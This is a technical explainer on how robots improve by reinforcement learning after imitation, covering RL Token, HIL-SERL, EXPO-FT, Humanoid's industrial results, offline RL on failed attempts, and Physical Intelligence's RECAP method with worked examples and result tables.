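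First, the team records one to ten hours of teleoperated demonstrations and fine-tunes the VLA on them by imitation. For each set of camera images, the VLA computes a long list of internal vectors. A small network couldn't learn from the whole list quickly, so the team trains an encoder to compress it into a single vector, the "RL token", and a decoder to reconstruct the list with the token's help. The decoder can only do this if the token keeps the important information about the scene. The team then freezes the VLA and the encoder, so neither changes during practice.

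The robot carries out 50 commands a second. The VLA proposes the next 50, and the first small network, the actor, edits them ten at a time. It takes in the RL token, the position of the arm and the ten proposed commands, and outputs ten commands of its own. The second network, the critic, is a Q-function, and its training target resembles QT-Opt's:

Q(x, a) → r + γ¹⁰ · Q(x′, a′)

Here x is the actor's view of the situation, a is its block of ten commands, r is the reward during those commands, and x′ and a′ are the next situation and block. The reward is 1 if a person judges that the attempt succeeded, and 0 otherwise. Using blocks reduces a five-second phase from 250 decisions to 25, so the value of success has to propagate back through fewer steps.

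Training adjusts the actor to minimize

−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

where ã is the VLA's proposal. The first term favors commands that the critic scores highly. The second penalizes the actor for moving away from the proposal, and β sets the size of the penalty. The actor therefore departs from the VLA only where the critic expects enough extra reward to pay for it. Early on, when the critic's estimates are still poor, the actor could settle into copying the proposal. To prevent this, the team blanks out the proposal in half of the training examples.

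The 0 or 1 label doesn't measure speed, so the incentive to be quick comes from the discount γ. If γ were 0.99 per command, for example, a success after 66 commands would be worth about 0.52 (0.99⁶⁶) at the start of the attempt, and a success after 146 commands only about 0.23.

Training still relies on an operator, who decides when to switch from the VLA to the actor, can take over if the robot gets stuck, and labels each outcome. Each task took 400 to 1,000 training attempts, which produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, not counting resets.

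### Faster than every demonstration, half the time

Xu and colleagues tested four tasks: driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, threading a zip tie through its slot, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. Each task takes 30 to 120 seconds, including a critical phase of 5 to 20 seconds in which the VLA most often slows down or fails. In the main tests, the robot started just before this phase and made 50 attempts at each task.

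The Ethernet cable task is the only one with published human times. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports the following median times per attempt.

| | Timesteps | Seconds, at 50 timesteps a second |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before practice | 228 | 4.6 |
| Teleoperators | 146 | 2.9 |
| After practice | 66 | 1.3 |

The VLA took 1.6 times as long as the teleoperators it had learned from, so part of the improvement only made up for speed lost in imitation. Practice then made the robot 2.2 times as fast as the teleoperators. The median somewhat overstates the improvement over the VLA, since the mean number of steps only halved, presumably because a few slow attempts pull the mean up.

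Half of the practiced robot's attempts were faster than every demonstration in the dataset. Because the demonstrators were experts, this is good evidence that the robot gained speed by more than just avoiding their hesitation. It doesn't show whether the robot is faster than the operators at their fastest, since Physical Intelligence doesn't report asking them to go as fast as they could. The company also doesn't report how long a person takes to plug in the cable by hand. Training for this task took two hours, including the 15 minutes of robot data.

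The robot also changed its technique. Before practice, it would approach the port, retreat a little, readjust and try again, sometimes several times. Afterward it usually pushed the connector in with one fluid movement. If it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid in. No demonstration had shown this useful movement, so the robot learned it from reward, as happened with QT-Opt's ketchup bottle. Many people wiggle a stiff plug the same way by hand, however, so the technique was new only compared with what the teleoperators had done.

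To isolate the reward's contribution, the team also fine-tuned the VLA by imitation on the corrections operators had made during practice. On the Ethernet task, where imitation was already reliable, this DAgger-style policy succeeded about as often as the one trained with reward. But it gained much less speed, because it copied corrections made at human speed.

On harder tasks it also made the robot more reliable. In the critical phase of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. When the robot had to do the whole task, including picking up the tools, the paper reports that success improved by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie. These gains are large, but they start from a low base, and a robot that still misses about one screw in three is far less reliable than a competent person.

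### From half the attempts to nearly all of them

An earlier system, HIL-SERL, shows how much reward can improve reliability. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks without a VLA. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practices while a person corrects it, often at first and less as it improves. A classifier trained on examples of success and failure gives a reward of 1 when the task appears complete in the camera images.

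The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a timing belt around pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt, usually 100 per task, and most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. Imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average. For most tasks, they had learned from the same amount of demonstration and correction, so the difference came from how each method used that help. An imitation policy learns to copy each correction, while RL also lets the robot find out whether the correction led to success and try variations on it.

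The average time for a task fell from 9.6 seconds with imitation to 5.4 with HIL-SERL. Luo and colleagues call these times superhuman, but in their results table they compare them with imitation policies, not people. That is a weak comparison if imitation policies are slower than the teleoperators they learned from. On the Ethernet task, the imitation policy took 1.6 times as long as its teleoperator. If the same held here, HIL-SERL, at 1.8 times the speed of imitation, would be only slightly faster than a teleoperator. The speed-up also varied by task. It was 3.7 times for fitting the top of the shelf, but only 1.2 times for passing an object between two arms. Flipping an object in a pan went only from 3.9 seconds to 3.8, probably because gravity sets much of the pace, although success rose from 46% to 100%.

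*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of practice with a VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The VLA proposes several sequences of commands, a small network makes a limited edit to each, and a Q-function picks the best from the originals and the edits. People can again step in with corrections. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data per task, the robot succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts on each of the eight tasks. The table shows how often two imitation policies succeeded in 30 attempts.

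| Task | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a toy egg with a spatula | 16 | 18 |
| Hanging the first light of a string | 23 | 18 |
| Hanging the second light | 21 | 25 |
| Plugging in the string of lights | 23 | 24 |
| Scooping candy | 22 | 28 |
| Picking up a cube | 22 | 26 |
| Putting a flower in a bottle | 14 | 24 |
| Striking a pool ball into a pocket | 23 | 14 |

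Corrections brought the candy task close to perfect without any reward. They helped little with the egg, and success at pool fell, though with 30 attempts some of these differences may be chance. Pool is well suited to reward because the outcome depends on the precise speed of one stroke, and a person who takes over partway through can't easily demonstrate the right speed.

Thirty successes in a row also don't prove that a robot is reliable, since one that fails one attempt in twenty would still have such a streak about a fifth of the time. The eight tasks together give 240 attempts without a failure, which is much stronger evidence that the method is reliable. But the main comparison measures success, so it doesn't show whether the robot was faster than its teleoperators.

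Dong and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL on four of these tasks, where it averaged 5.5 successes out of 30. On the cube task it had none at first and 27 after additional training. They attribute the low scores to the wider range of starting positions in their tests. HIL-SERL also failed on Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, where the robot received 50 commands a second instead of 10 and had no fixed boundary on where the arm could explore. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than its inventors did, but these results suggest that the perfect scores from 2024 depended on the conditions of those experiments.

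### A company's results on industrial tasks

Humanoid reports similar gains on tasks it wants to sell robots for. In its account of KinetIQ Ascend, two-armed robots started with cloned policies and then practiced on real hardware for several days.

| Task | Robot time | Successes per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | about 5 days | 291 → 412 | 60% → 67% of grasps |
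| Handing a bottle to a person | about 3 days | up 85% | 80% → 98% |
| Lifting a tote with both arms | about 4 days | 122 → 279 | 77.6% → 98.9% |

For the rings, the engineers used a speed curriculum. The cloned policy normally runs at 60 frames per second, meaning the robot goes through 60 planned positions each second. Since faster playback alone spoils the grasp, Humanoid increased the rate to 75 and let RL correct the timing, then increased it again to 90. In its example run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 at the first increase and recovered with practice, and much the same happened at the second. Going straight to 90 would have left the robot with too few successes to learn from.

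The curriculum helps because a robot practicing by trial and error tries small random variations on what it already does, and is unlikely to find one that is 50% faster. In Humanoid's method, the engineers set the speed and use RL to train the robot to do the task at that speed. At 1.5 times the original playback rate, the average ring cycle fell from 27.2 seconds to 19.5, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The robot moved about 2.2 rings per cycle before and after, so nearly all of the gain in output came from shorter cycles.

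Humanoid also checked whether training was what improved its robots' scores. Conditions at a work station drift over several days, so scores can rise even if training isn't working. In about one attempt in ten, the robot therefore used the original policy, frozen before practice. In one run, the practiced policy's reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so RL had achieved nothing. Humanoid measures all its reported gains against a baseline that ran over the same period, which makes them more credible than a before-and-after comparison, although the company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself.

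Its title refers to "superhuman speed", but the account gives no times for people doing the same work. The robot can move faster than in the teleoperated data by playing a plan at 1.5 times the demonstrated rate. But even after practice, it needed 12.8 seconds on average to take hold of a tote and lift it to chest height, which a warehouse worker could probably do in two or three. At 98.9% success and 279 totes an hour, it would also fail about three times an hour. Humanoid's target of 99.9% would mean roughly one failure every three and a half hours. The company expects more practice to close the gap, because the robot reaches 100% in simulation and its progress on real hardware has followed the same curve so far, but it is uncertain whether the last part of the curve will match too.

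### Where a reward added little

Gains from practice carry over only partly to other objects. In the handover task, Humanoid's robot practiced only with water bottles. Its output rose by 40% with snack cans, which have a similar shape, but by only 13% with small soft bags. Humanoid says that the original policy was already good with bags, and that the best way to grasp one is a technique the robot never had a chance to practice.

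Practice in simulation is cheaper, but it too can transfer unevenly. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained π0.5 by imitation on real and simulated demonstrations. They then used RL in the simulator while continuing to train on the real demonstrations, so that the policy would keep working on the real robot. Success at opening a real drawer rose from 10% to 65% in tests of 20 attempts, but success at pushing the cube named in an instruction rose only from 10% to 18.3%.

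Nearly all of these systems also needed imitation to get started. A robot that never succeeds gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so it can't learn from the reward what to change. Dong and colleagues therefore add demonstrations until the policy succeeds about 40% of the time before starting RL. When Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections from HIL-SERL, it scored 0% on all three tasks they tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it reached 100% at flipping the object, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at assembling a car dashboard. In RL Token, removing the penalty for moving away from the VLA's proposal hurt performance more than any other change.

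Starting from imitation can also limit how much a robot improves. DSRL, another method for improving a VLA with reward, only chooses among movements the VLA could already produce. In Dong and colleagues' tests on four tasks, it averaged 19 successes out of 30, against 18.8 for the imitation policy it started from. On the Ethernet task, it was reliable but much slower than RL Token. To do much better than its teleoperators, a robot has to imitate them well enough at first to succeed sometimes, and then have enough freedom to move differently from them.

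Better demonstrations can provide some of the same speed without a reward. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, a robot learned to stack cups from recordings of people using a handheld gripper. It took 6.02 seconds to build a three-cup pyramid. After the researchers adjusted the demonstrations to the pace of the fastest quarter and ran the policy somewhat faster still, it took 3.50 seconds and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, as often as before. Arachchige and colleagues' sped-up policy, learned from teleoperation on a different robot, took 14.71 seconds to build the same pyramid and succeeded 40% of the time.

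Improving the controller, the software that turns planned positions into motor commands, also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced a standard controller with one that plans within the robot's physical limits, the same cloned towel-folding policy went from 13% to 97% success. Some of the slowness and unreliability blamed on imitation therefore comes from the remote controls or the motor software, and engineers can fix it without RL. The pace still comes from people, though, whereas RL Token's fastest insertions were faster than any in the robot's data.

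## Why does imitation waste failed attempts?

Robots fail often while they practice. Behavior cloning trains a robot to copy every recorded movement, so it can't make good use of failed attempts. Laboratories that use this method therefore usually delete those attempts before training, and lose whatever the robot could have learned from them.

### Copying a mistake

Imitation training raises the probability of every recorded action, whether or not the attempt succeeded. In the cup example, the teleoperators take the cup by the rim 70% of the time, which works in half of attempts, and by the handle 30% of the time, which works in 90%. Suppose a robot that copies them perfectly makes 100 attempts of its own and fails 38 times, 35 with the rim grip and 3 with the handle. If engineers add those 38 failures to 100 original demonstrations, 105 of the 138 examples show the rim grip. A robot trained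 on the larger dataset uses the rim 76% of the time, and its success rate falls from 62% to 60%.

RT-1 shows how much data imitation can waste. To test whether the model could learn from another robot's experience, Brohan and colleagues added recordings from QT-Opt's industrial arms to its training data. QT-Opt had learned from all of its more than 580,000 stored attempts, including failures, but RT-1 used only the 209,000 successful ones. If both papers count the same attempts, that left out about 370,000, or nearly two thirds. Such a high failure rate is plausible because Kalashnikov and colleagues started collecting data with a simple scripted policy that succeeded only 15% to 30% of the time, and switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50% of the time.

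The successes alone were useful. RT-1's success at picking objects out of a bin, on its own type of robot, rose from 22% to 39%, while its score on the usual kitchen tasks slipped only from 92% to 90%. Another experiment added 518,000 successful attempts by a policy trained with RL in simulation, and real-world success with objects that had appeared only in the simulator rose from 23% to 87%. So a clone can learn skills that another policy discovered through reward, but not what that policy learned about which actions fail.

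### A success filter is a reward

Deleting failures may look like tidying the data, but under one condition it is exactly a form of RL. Let τ stand for a whole attempt, π(τ) for the probability that the policy produces it, and R(τ) for its reward. A *policy gradient* method increases the average reward by changing the network in this direction:

average over attempts of R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)

Here ∇ log π(τ) is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes the attempt τ more likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the term for every failed attempt is multiplied by zero. The update then moves the network in the same direction as cloning the successes would, provided the attempts come from the current policy.

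After a few updates the policy has changed and the attempts are out of date. Even then, cloning the successes raises a lower bound on the success rate, as Qin and Springenberg (2025) showed in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out step by step, is short. Let μ be the policy, or the group of people, that produced the data. The new policy's success rate equals the average over the old attempts of

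R(τ) · π(τ) / μ(τ)

because the ratio corrects for attempts that the new policy would make more or less often than the old one. (This requires that μ sometimes produces everything π does.) Any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u, so

success rate of π ≥ average of R(τ) · (1 + log π(τ) − log μ(τ))

Training can change only the log π(τ) term on the right-hand side, and that term counts only for successes, so maximizing the right-hand side means cloning the successes. The two sides are equal when the new policy is the same as the old one, and the gap between them can grow as the new policy changes. For a clone of the successful cup attempts, the lower bound on the success rate is 64.5%, and the true rate is 67%.

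A laboratory that keeps only successful attempts is therefore using a crude reward. A clumsy success counts as much as a smooth one, and every movement within it gets the same weight, including mistakes the robot later corrected. A near miss is discarded just like an attempt that failed immediately.

Even a crude reward can greatly improve a robot's performance if the robot keeps collecting new attempts. Each round of practicing, filtering and retraining multiplies the odds that the robot grips the handle by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After five rounds, a perfect learner would use the handle 89% of the time and succeed in 86% of attempts. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) extends this view of filtering and retraining to reinforcement learning as a whole. Filtered cloning is still a standard baseline. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation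 Steering (COAST)* (2026) runs Physical Intelligence's π0.5 30 times on each simulated task and fine-tunes it on the successful attempts.

### Letting failures count

A policy gradient method can learn from failures by subtracting a *baseline* from the reward, usually the average reward. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the baseline is 0.8. Each success then has a weight of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and each failure has a weight of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Training directly lowers the probability of the actions the robot took when it failed, and one failure counts four times as much as one success.

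With fresh attempts, the baseline makes the update more precise without changing its average direction. The average direction stays the same because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so making successes more likely already makes failures less likely. In a small batch, a mediocre grip may succeed a few times by luck, and a success filter would reinforce it. With a baseline, the same grip's failures cancel much of that effect. For the cup, where the average is 62%, subtracting the baseline cuts the variance of the update by a factor of about 4.6, so the robot could learn as reliably from less than a quarter as many attempts.

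But negative weights are risky with old data. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) analyzed the problem for language models in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. For each stored failure, training increases −log π(τ), which grows without limit as the failure's probability approaches zero, and the resulting changes to the network eventually ruin the policy. This doesn't happen with fresh data, because the policy rarely repeats attempts that have become unlikely. In tests on math problems, the simple method got much worse as the model moved away from the policy that had produced the data.

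Training only on successes avoids this problem, but it also keeps the model close to the policy that produced the data, which limits how much the model can improve before it needs new attempts. Le Roux and colleagues instead multiply each failure's weight by π(τ)/μ(τ), capped at 1, so a failure loses its influence once the policy is unlikely to repeat it. Their method did better than the alternatives they tested. They didn't try it on robots, but reusing attempts would be useful there too because real attempts are slow to collect.

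### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a baseline, every movement in an attempt gets the same weight. If the robot reaches for the cup well and then closes its fingers too soon, a weight of −0.8 discourages the good reach along with the bad grip. A Q-function like QT-Opt's can score the reach higher than the grip because it gives each action its own value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

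Suppose a cup is in the corner of a bin, and picking it up takes three steps: pull it into the open, put the open fingers around it, then grip and lift. The robot has three stored attempts, each from a different starting point. The numbers in brackets are the values Q-learning arrives at with γ = 0.9 and no time penalty.

| Attempt | Cup at the start | First movement | Second movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
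| A | In the corner | Pulls it into the open (0.81) | Closes the fingers too soon (0) | Failure |
| B | In the open | Puts the fingers around it (0.9) | Lifts with a loose grip (0) | Failure |
| C | Between the fingers | Grips firmly and lifts (1) | None | Success |

Gripping firmly earns the reward of 1. Attempt B failed, but its first movement put the cup between the fingers, the position from which C succeeded, so that movement is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first movement in A brought the cup to where B started, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value in A then falls from 0.81 to 0, so the second movement was the mistake. If the robot takes the highest-valued action each time, it pulls the cup out, puts its fingers around it, and lifts it with a firm grip. None of the attempts contained that sequence. Joining parts of different attempts like this is called *stitching*. A success filter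 would keep only C, so the clone would have no example of what to do with a cup in the corner.

Stitching still needs at least one success. Without attempt C, every reward would be 0, and so would every value. The network also has to recognize the end of A's first movement and the start of B as the same situation, even though the camera images will differ.

A third difficulty is that the network may overestimate an action that nobody has tried. If that action then looks like the best next one, the error spreads backward to the estimates for earlier steps. A robot that is still practicing will try the action and discover the error, but *offline RL* trains only on stored attempts, so it can't correct the error this way.

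### Do stored failures help in practice?

Less than a year after RT-1, a Google team with many of the same members tested offline RL on much the same tasks. *Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) combined about 38,000 of RT-1's demonstrations, at most 100 per task, with about 20,000 failed attempts by robots running cloned policies. The team discarded the robots' successes so that their method would not train on more successful attempts than a policy cloned from the demonstrations. To avoid overestimating untried actions, training pushed their estimated values toward 0, the lowest possible reward. Performance in simulation collapsed without this step.

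The table compares Q-Transformer with RT-1's cloning method, which was trained only on the demonstrations, and with two other reward-based methods, whose training data included the same failures.

| Tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | IQL | RT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects into or out of drawers (18) | 64% | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| Opening and closing drawers (7) | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
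| Moving one object near another (47) | 71% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Average of the three rows | 56% | 33% | 27% | 25% |

Q-Transformer's average is more than twice RT-1's, but that average gives the seven drawer-opening tasks the same total weight as the 47 tasks in the row below. If every task counts equally, Q-Transformer still leads by a wide margin, about 66% to 42%. By that measure, Decision Transformer (39%) and IQL (43%) did about as well as RT-1's cloning, so having the failed attempts was not enough to beat it. Q-Transformer and RT-1 also differ in both training method and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Q-Transformer's lead came from the failures.

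Q-Transformer's lead over RT-1 shrank when there were more successes to copy. In a preliminary experiment with about 115,000 successful and 185,000 failed episodes, Q-Transformer succeeded 88% of the time and RT-1 82%, so failures are probably most valuable when successes are scarce.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) proved in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that if the data come from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the task, no method can do much better than cloning. Offline RL has an advantage when the data are noisy, the task is long, or only a few moments require precision. While a robot arm is approaching a cup, for example, many different movements are good enough, and rewards help the robot identify them, but a clone is trained to reproduce the expert's particular choices even where they don't matter. In the theory,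 a clone's shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, even if it copies only the best attempts. With offline RL, the shortfall can grow with only the square root of the length, as long as the noisy data cover the situations that a good policy would reach.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated manipulation tasks, using a scripted program as the expert. The noisy data included failed attempts by a less accurate version of the script. For each task, the datasets were the same size.

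| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data, untuned | Offline RL, expert data, tuned | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Offline RL learned far more from data containing mistakes than from clean demonstrations. Tuning also made a big difference, and two of the researchers had helped invent the method they used, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), so they knew how to tune it well. On four tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL and cloning performed about equally well.

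Human data gave offline RL much more trouble in Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. One of their tests looks like an ideal case for learning from failure. A person controlled a simulated arm from 100 starting positions, twice from each. Once they put a can in the correct bin, and once they tossed it outside. A method that uses rewards should easily work out which movements to avoid, but CQL succeeded only 6% of the time and another offline RL method, BCQ, 45%. Plain cloning reached 64%, and cloning with a memory of recent moments reached 70%. (A perfect clone of this data would succeed half the time. The team reported the best score from each training run, which probably helps explain why the clones did better than that.)

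With data generated by a partly trained RL program, BCQ lifted a cube in 91% of attempts, compared with 71% for the better of the two clones. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act on their memory of what they just did as well as on what they currently see. That may make human data hard to learn from for a Q-function that uses only one moment at a time as input. IRIS, which combines learned values with a memory, got the best score on the can test, 75%, but its lead over cloning with memory is small enough to be chance.

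More recent results favor Q-functions, at least for data that robots collect themselves. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) started with cloned policies that succeeded 30% to 65% of the time on six simulated tasks. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, the robot made 200 attempts and the team retrained on everything collected so far. Cloning all the attempts worked worst on every task, because it copied the failures. Cloning only the successes helped at first but soon leveled off, often well below what a Q-function achieved, and larger batches made little difference. So the repeated filtering that works so well for the ideal cup robot seems to stall in practice. The team suspects the cause is a lack of variety, since the robots trained with a Q-function ended up succeeding in a wider range of ways.

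How the robot used the Q-function also mattered. The best method left the policy as a clone, had it propose several actions, and carried out the one with the highest value. Using the values to decide how strongly to copy each stored action worked much worse, which may explain why some earlier studies found little benefit. When a real robot had to hang a roll of tape on a hook, three rounds of the best method raised its success rate by 30%.

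*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, reports a similar advantage on a real humanoid robot erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. When the robot was about to fail, a person took over, often hesitantly, because a humanoid with jointed hands is hard to control remotely. The reward was −1 for every step, with a penalty of 500 for failing. On one recording, the learned values dropped while the robot was failing to erase the writing and rose when it went back and finished the job, much as in the three-step grasp. Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. The method also beat filtered cloning on average, which the researchers attribute partly to its use of negative examples. Each round also included human corrections, so the improvement can't be due to the failures alone. But a DAgger-style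 policy that simply copied the corrections did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations, so the corrections alone were not enough.

### Using a failure as a different success

It is possible to learn from some failures without scoring them. Suppose a robot's instruction is "place redbull can upright" and it knocks the can over instead. RT-1 also had the instruction "knock redbull can over", and the recording is a good example of that. If an engineer changes the caption, the same images and actions can go into the ordinary cloning loss with the new instruction i′:

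−log π(a | x, i′)

This is *hindsight relabeling*. A person or a program has to describe what happened, but nobody has to say whether it was good.

Relabeling works only if the robot achieved something that a person might ask for. QT-Opt's robots only had to lift an object, and a gripper that closed on air had achieved nothing useful. Relabeling would have made few of the roughly 370,000 attempts that RT-1 left out usable. Relabeling also teaches the robot a different task from the one it failed. The relabeled recording contains no example of standing the can up, and it doesn't directly make the robot less likely to knock the can over the next time someone asks the robot to stand it up.

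A subtler problem is that relabeling failed attempts can make an unreliable action look reliable. Suppose a robot tries ten times to move a can near an apple by tossing it, and succeeds once. In the other nine attempts, the can lands near something else, and each attempt gets a new caption naming that object. The dataset now contains ten tosses, all labeled as successes. A clone would learn to toss the can whenever someone asks it to move one, even though it would usually miss. If the nine misses stayed in the data as failures at the original instruction, a training method could learn how unreliable tossing is, but only if it can learn from a reward of 0.

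## How does a large robot model learn from its own failures?

Most failed attempts contain good movements as well as bad ones. RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence used to train its VLA π\*0.6, grades each short stretch of an attempt separately, so the model can learn from both kinds of movement. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin and colleagues first described it in November 2025 and published a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

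RECAP trains π\*0.6 on failures by keeping the ordinary imitation training and adding each grade to the model's text input. A policy gradient, the textbook method, doesn't suit this kind of model because it needs the probability that the policy assigns to each action. π\*0.6 doesn't readily provide that probability because it generates movements in much the same way as a diffusion policy.

### One round of practice

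RECAP starts from a VLA that Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, on several types of robot. For each new task, people record more demonstrations, and engineers fine-tune the VLA on them by imitation until it can do the task some of the time. The robot then practices the task in rounds, each with five steps.

1. Robots attempt the task many times. They make some attempts alone, and in others an expert teleoperator watches and takes over when something goes wrong.
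2. A person judges whether each attempt succeeded.
3. The engineers train a value function on all the data for the task so far.
4. The value function is used to label each recorded action as positive or negative.
5. The engineers retrain the VLA on all the data, with the labels.

Each round restarts both networks from their original pretrained versions because the team found that this prevented drift. Retraining takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor, ranging from 20 to 520 hours depending on the task.

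The reward is the same for every task:

- −1 for each step while the attempt is going on
- 0 at the end if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the end if it failed, where C is a large number

At 50 commands a second, each extra second takes 50 points off the score, so the robot is rewarded for being quick as well as careful. QT-Opt's software could check for a grasp automatically, but here a person has to mark each attempt as a success or failure.

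The value function is a smaller network with the same design as the VLA. It takes in the camera images and the instruction, and predicts the total reward from that moment to the end of the attempt. It does this by assigning a probability to each of 201 bins that cover the range of possible totals. Training raises the probability of the bin containing the total the robot later received. The value, V, is the probability-weighted average of the bins.

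Suppose a robot usually picks up a cup in four seconds, or 200 steps, but in one attempt out of ten it knocks the cup off the table after four seconds instead. If C is 1,000, a success has a total of −200 and a failure has a total of −1,200. At the start of an attempt, a well-trained value function puts 90% of the probability near −200 and 10% near −1,200, and the average is

V = 0.9 × (−200) + 0.1 × (−1,200) = −300

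RECAP's value function predicts what usually happened next in the data, whereas the Q-functions of QT-Opt and Q-Transformer are trained on targets that assume the robot takes the best available action next. If the robot has nearly always failed from some position, RECAP gives that position a low value, even if a better move would have saved the attempt. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could be better in principle, but they found their value function simple and very reliable. Repeating the rounds partly makes up for the difference, since each new value function learns from a better policy's attempts.

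### Grading a failed attempt

To find out whether a movement helped, RECAP compares the value before it with the value one second (50 steps) later:

advantage = reward during the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

The table applies this to one failed attempt at the cup. The values after the first are invented for the example.

| Second | What the robot does | Value before → after | Advantage |
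|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches toward the cup | −300 → −220 | −50 − 220 + 300 = +30 |
| 2 | Hovers beside it | −220 → −220 | −50 − 220 + 220 = −50 |
| 3 | Closes its fingers too soon and tips the cup | −220 → −600 | −50 − 600 + 220 = −430 |
| 4 | Pushes the cup off the table | −600 → −1,000 (the penalty) | −50 − 1,000 + 600 = −450 |

If the threshold for a positive label is 0, the reach is labeled positive and the other three movements negative. A success filter would have thrown away the good reach along with the rest. The four advantages add up to −900, the attempt's actual total of −1,200 minus the −300 that the value function predicted at the start. The value function divides the blame among the movements without changing how bad the attempt was overall.

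The value function also scores individual moments within successful attempts. In one recording that Amin and colleagues show, the robot finished folding a shirt, but along the way its left arm swung up and crumpled it. The value function gave that moment a negative advantage.

A mistake is harder to identify when it causes trouble only later. To make espresso, the robot has to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and lock it into the machine. If the robot grips it at the wrong angle, the failure shows up at the machine, perhaps much later than the one second that the calculation covers. RECAP can still trace the failure to the grip, but only if the value function has learned that images of a badly held portafilter tend to come before a long struggle, so that the value falls as soon as the robot takes hold.

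### Training on mistakes without repeating them

In the last step of a round, the VLA trains on every recorded action, good or bad. Its text input contains the instruction, followed by "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". If L is this label, training lowers

−log π(a | x, i, L)

which is the behavior-cloning loss with one more input. (For continuous movements, the team uses a related loss that doesn't require the exact probability.) The network learns how the robot moves in stretches labeled positive and how it moves in stretches labeled negative. When the robot goes to work, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive", so the network generates movements like the ones that had that label in training. The tipped cup is still in the training data, but under a label that the software never uses at run time.

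The bad actions are worth keeping because large networks tend to generalize better with more data. Running the finished policy takes no more computation than running an ordinary VLA, since the robot doesn't need the value function after training.

The labels can also help the robot more than a record of which attempts succeeded would. In the cup example with two grips, labeling whole attempts as successes or failures raised the success rate only from 62% to 67%. If the labels instead reflected how well each grip works on average, every handle grip would be positive and every rim grip negative. The robot would then always use the handle and succeed 90% of the time. RECAP's labels probably fall between these two kinds. They depend on how the attempt looks one second later, so a lucky rim grip can still get a positive label.

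The threshold determines how many actions are labeled positive. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they made it much stricter, so that only about 10% did. The company also labels its human demonstrations this way, and only about 30% of the teleoperators' actions in the original training data counted as positive.

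The team can also strengthen the label's effect after training. They leave the label out of 30% of the training examples so the network also learns to generate movements without it. The software can then compute the movement with and without "Advantage: positive" and exaggerate the difference. Too much exaggeration makes the robot's movements overly aggressive, so the team relies mainly on the threshold.

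### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. They compared the final policies with the versions that had learned the task from demonstrations but had not yet practiced it. Throughput here means successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
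| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 alone | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Assembling, labeling and stacking boxes | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput fell in the first round, then doubled in the second |

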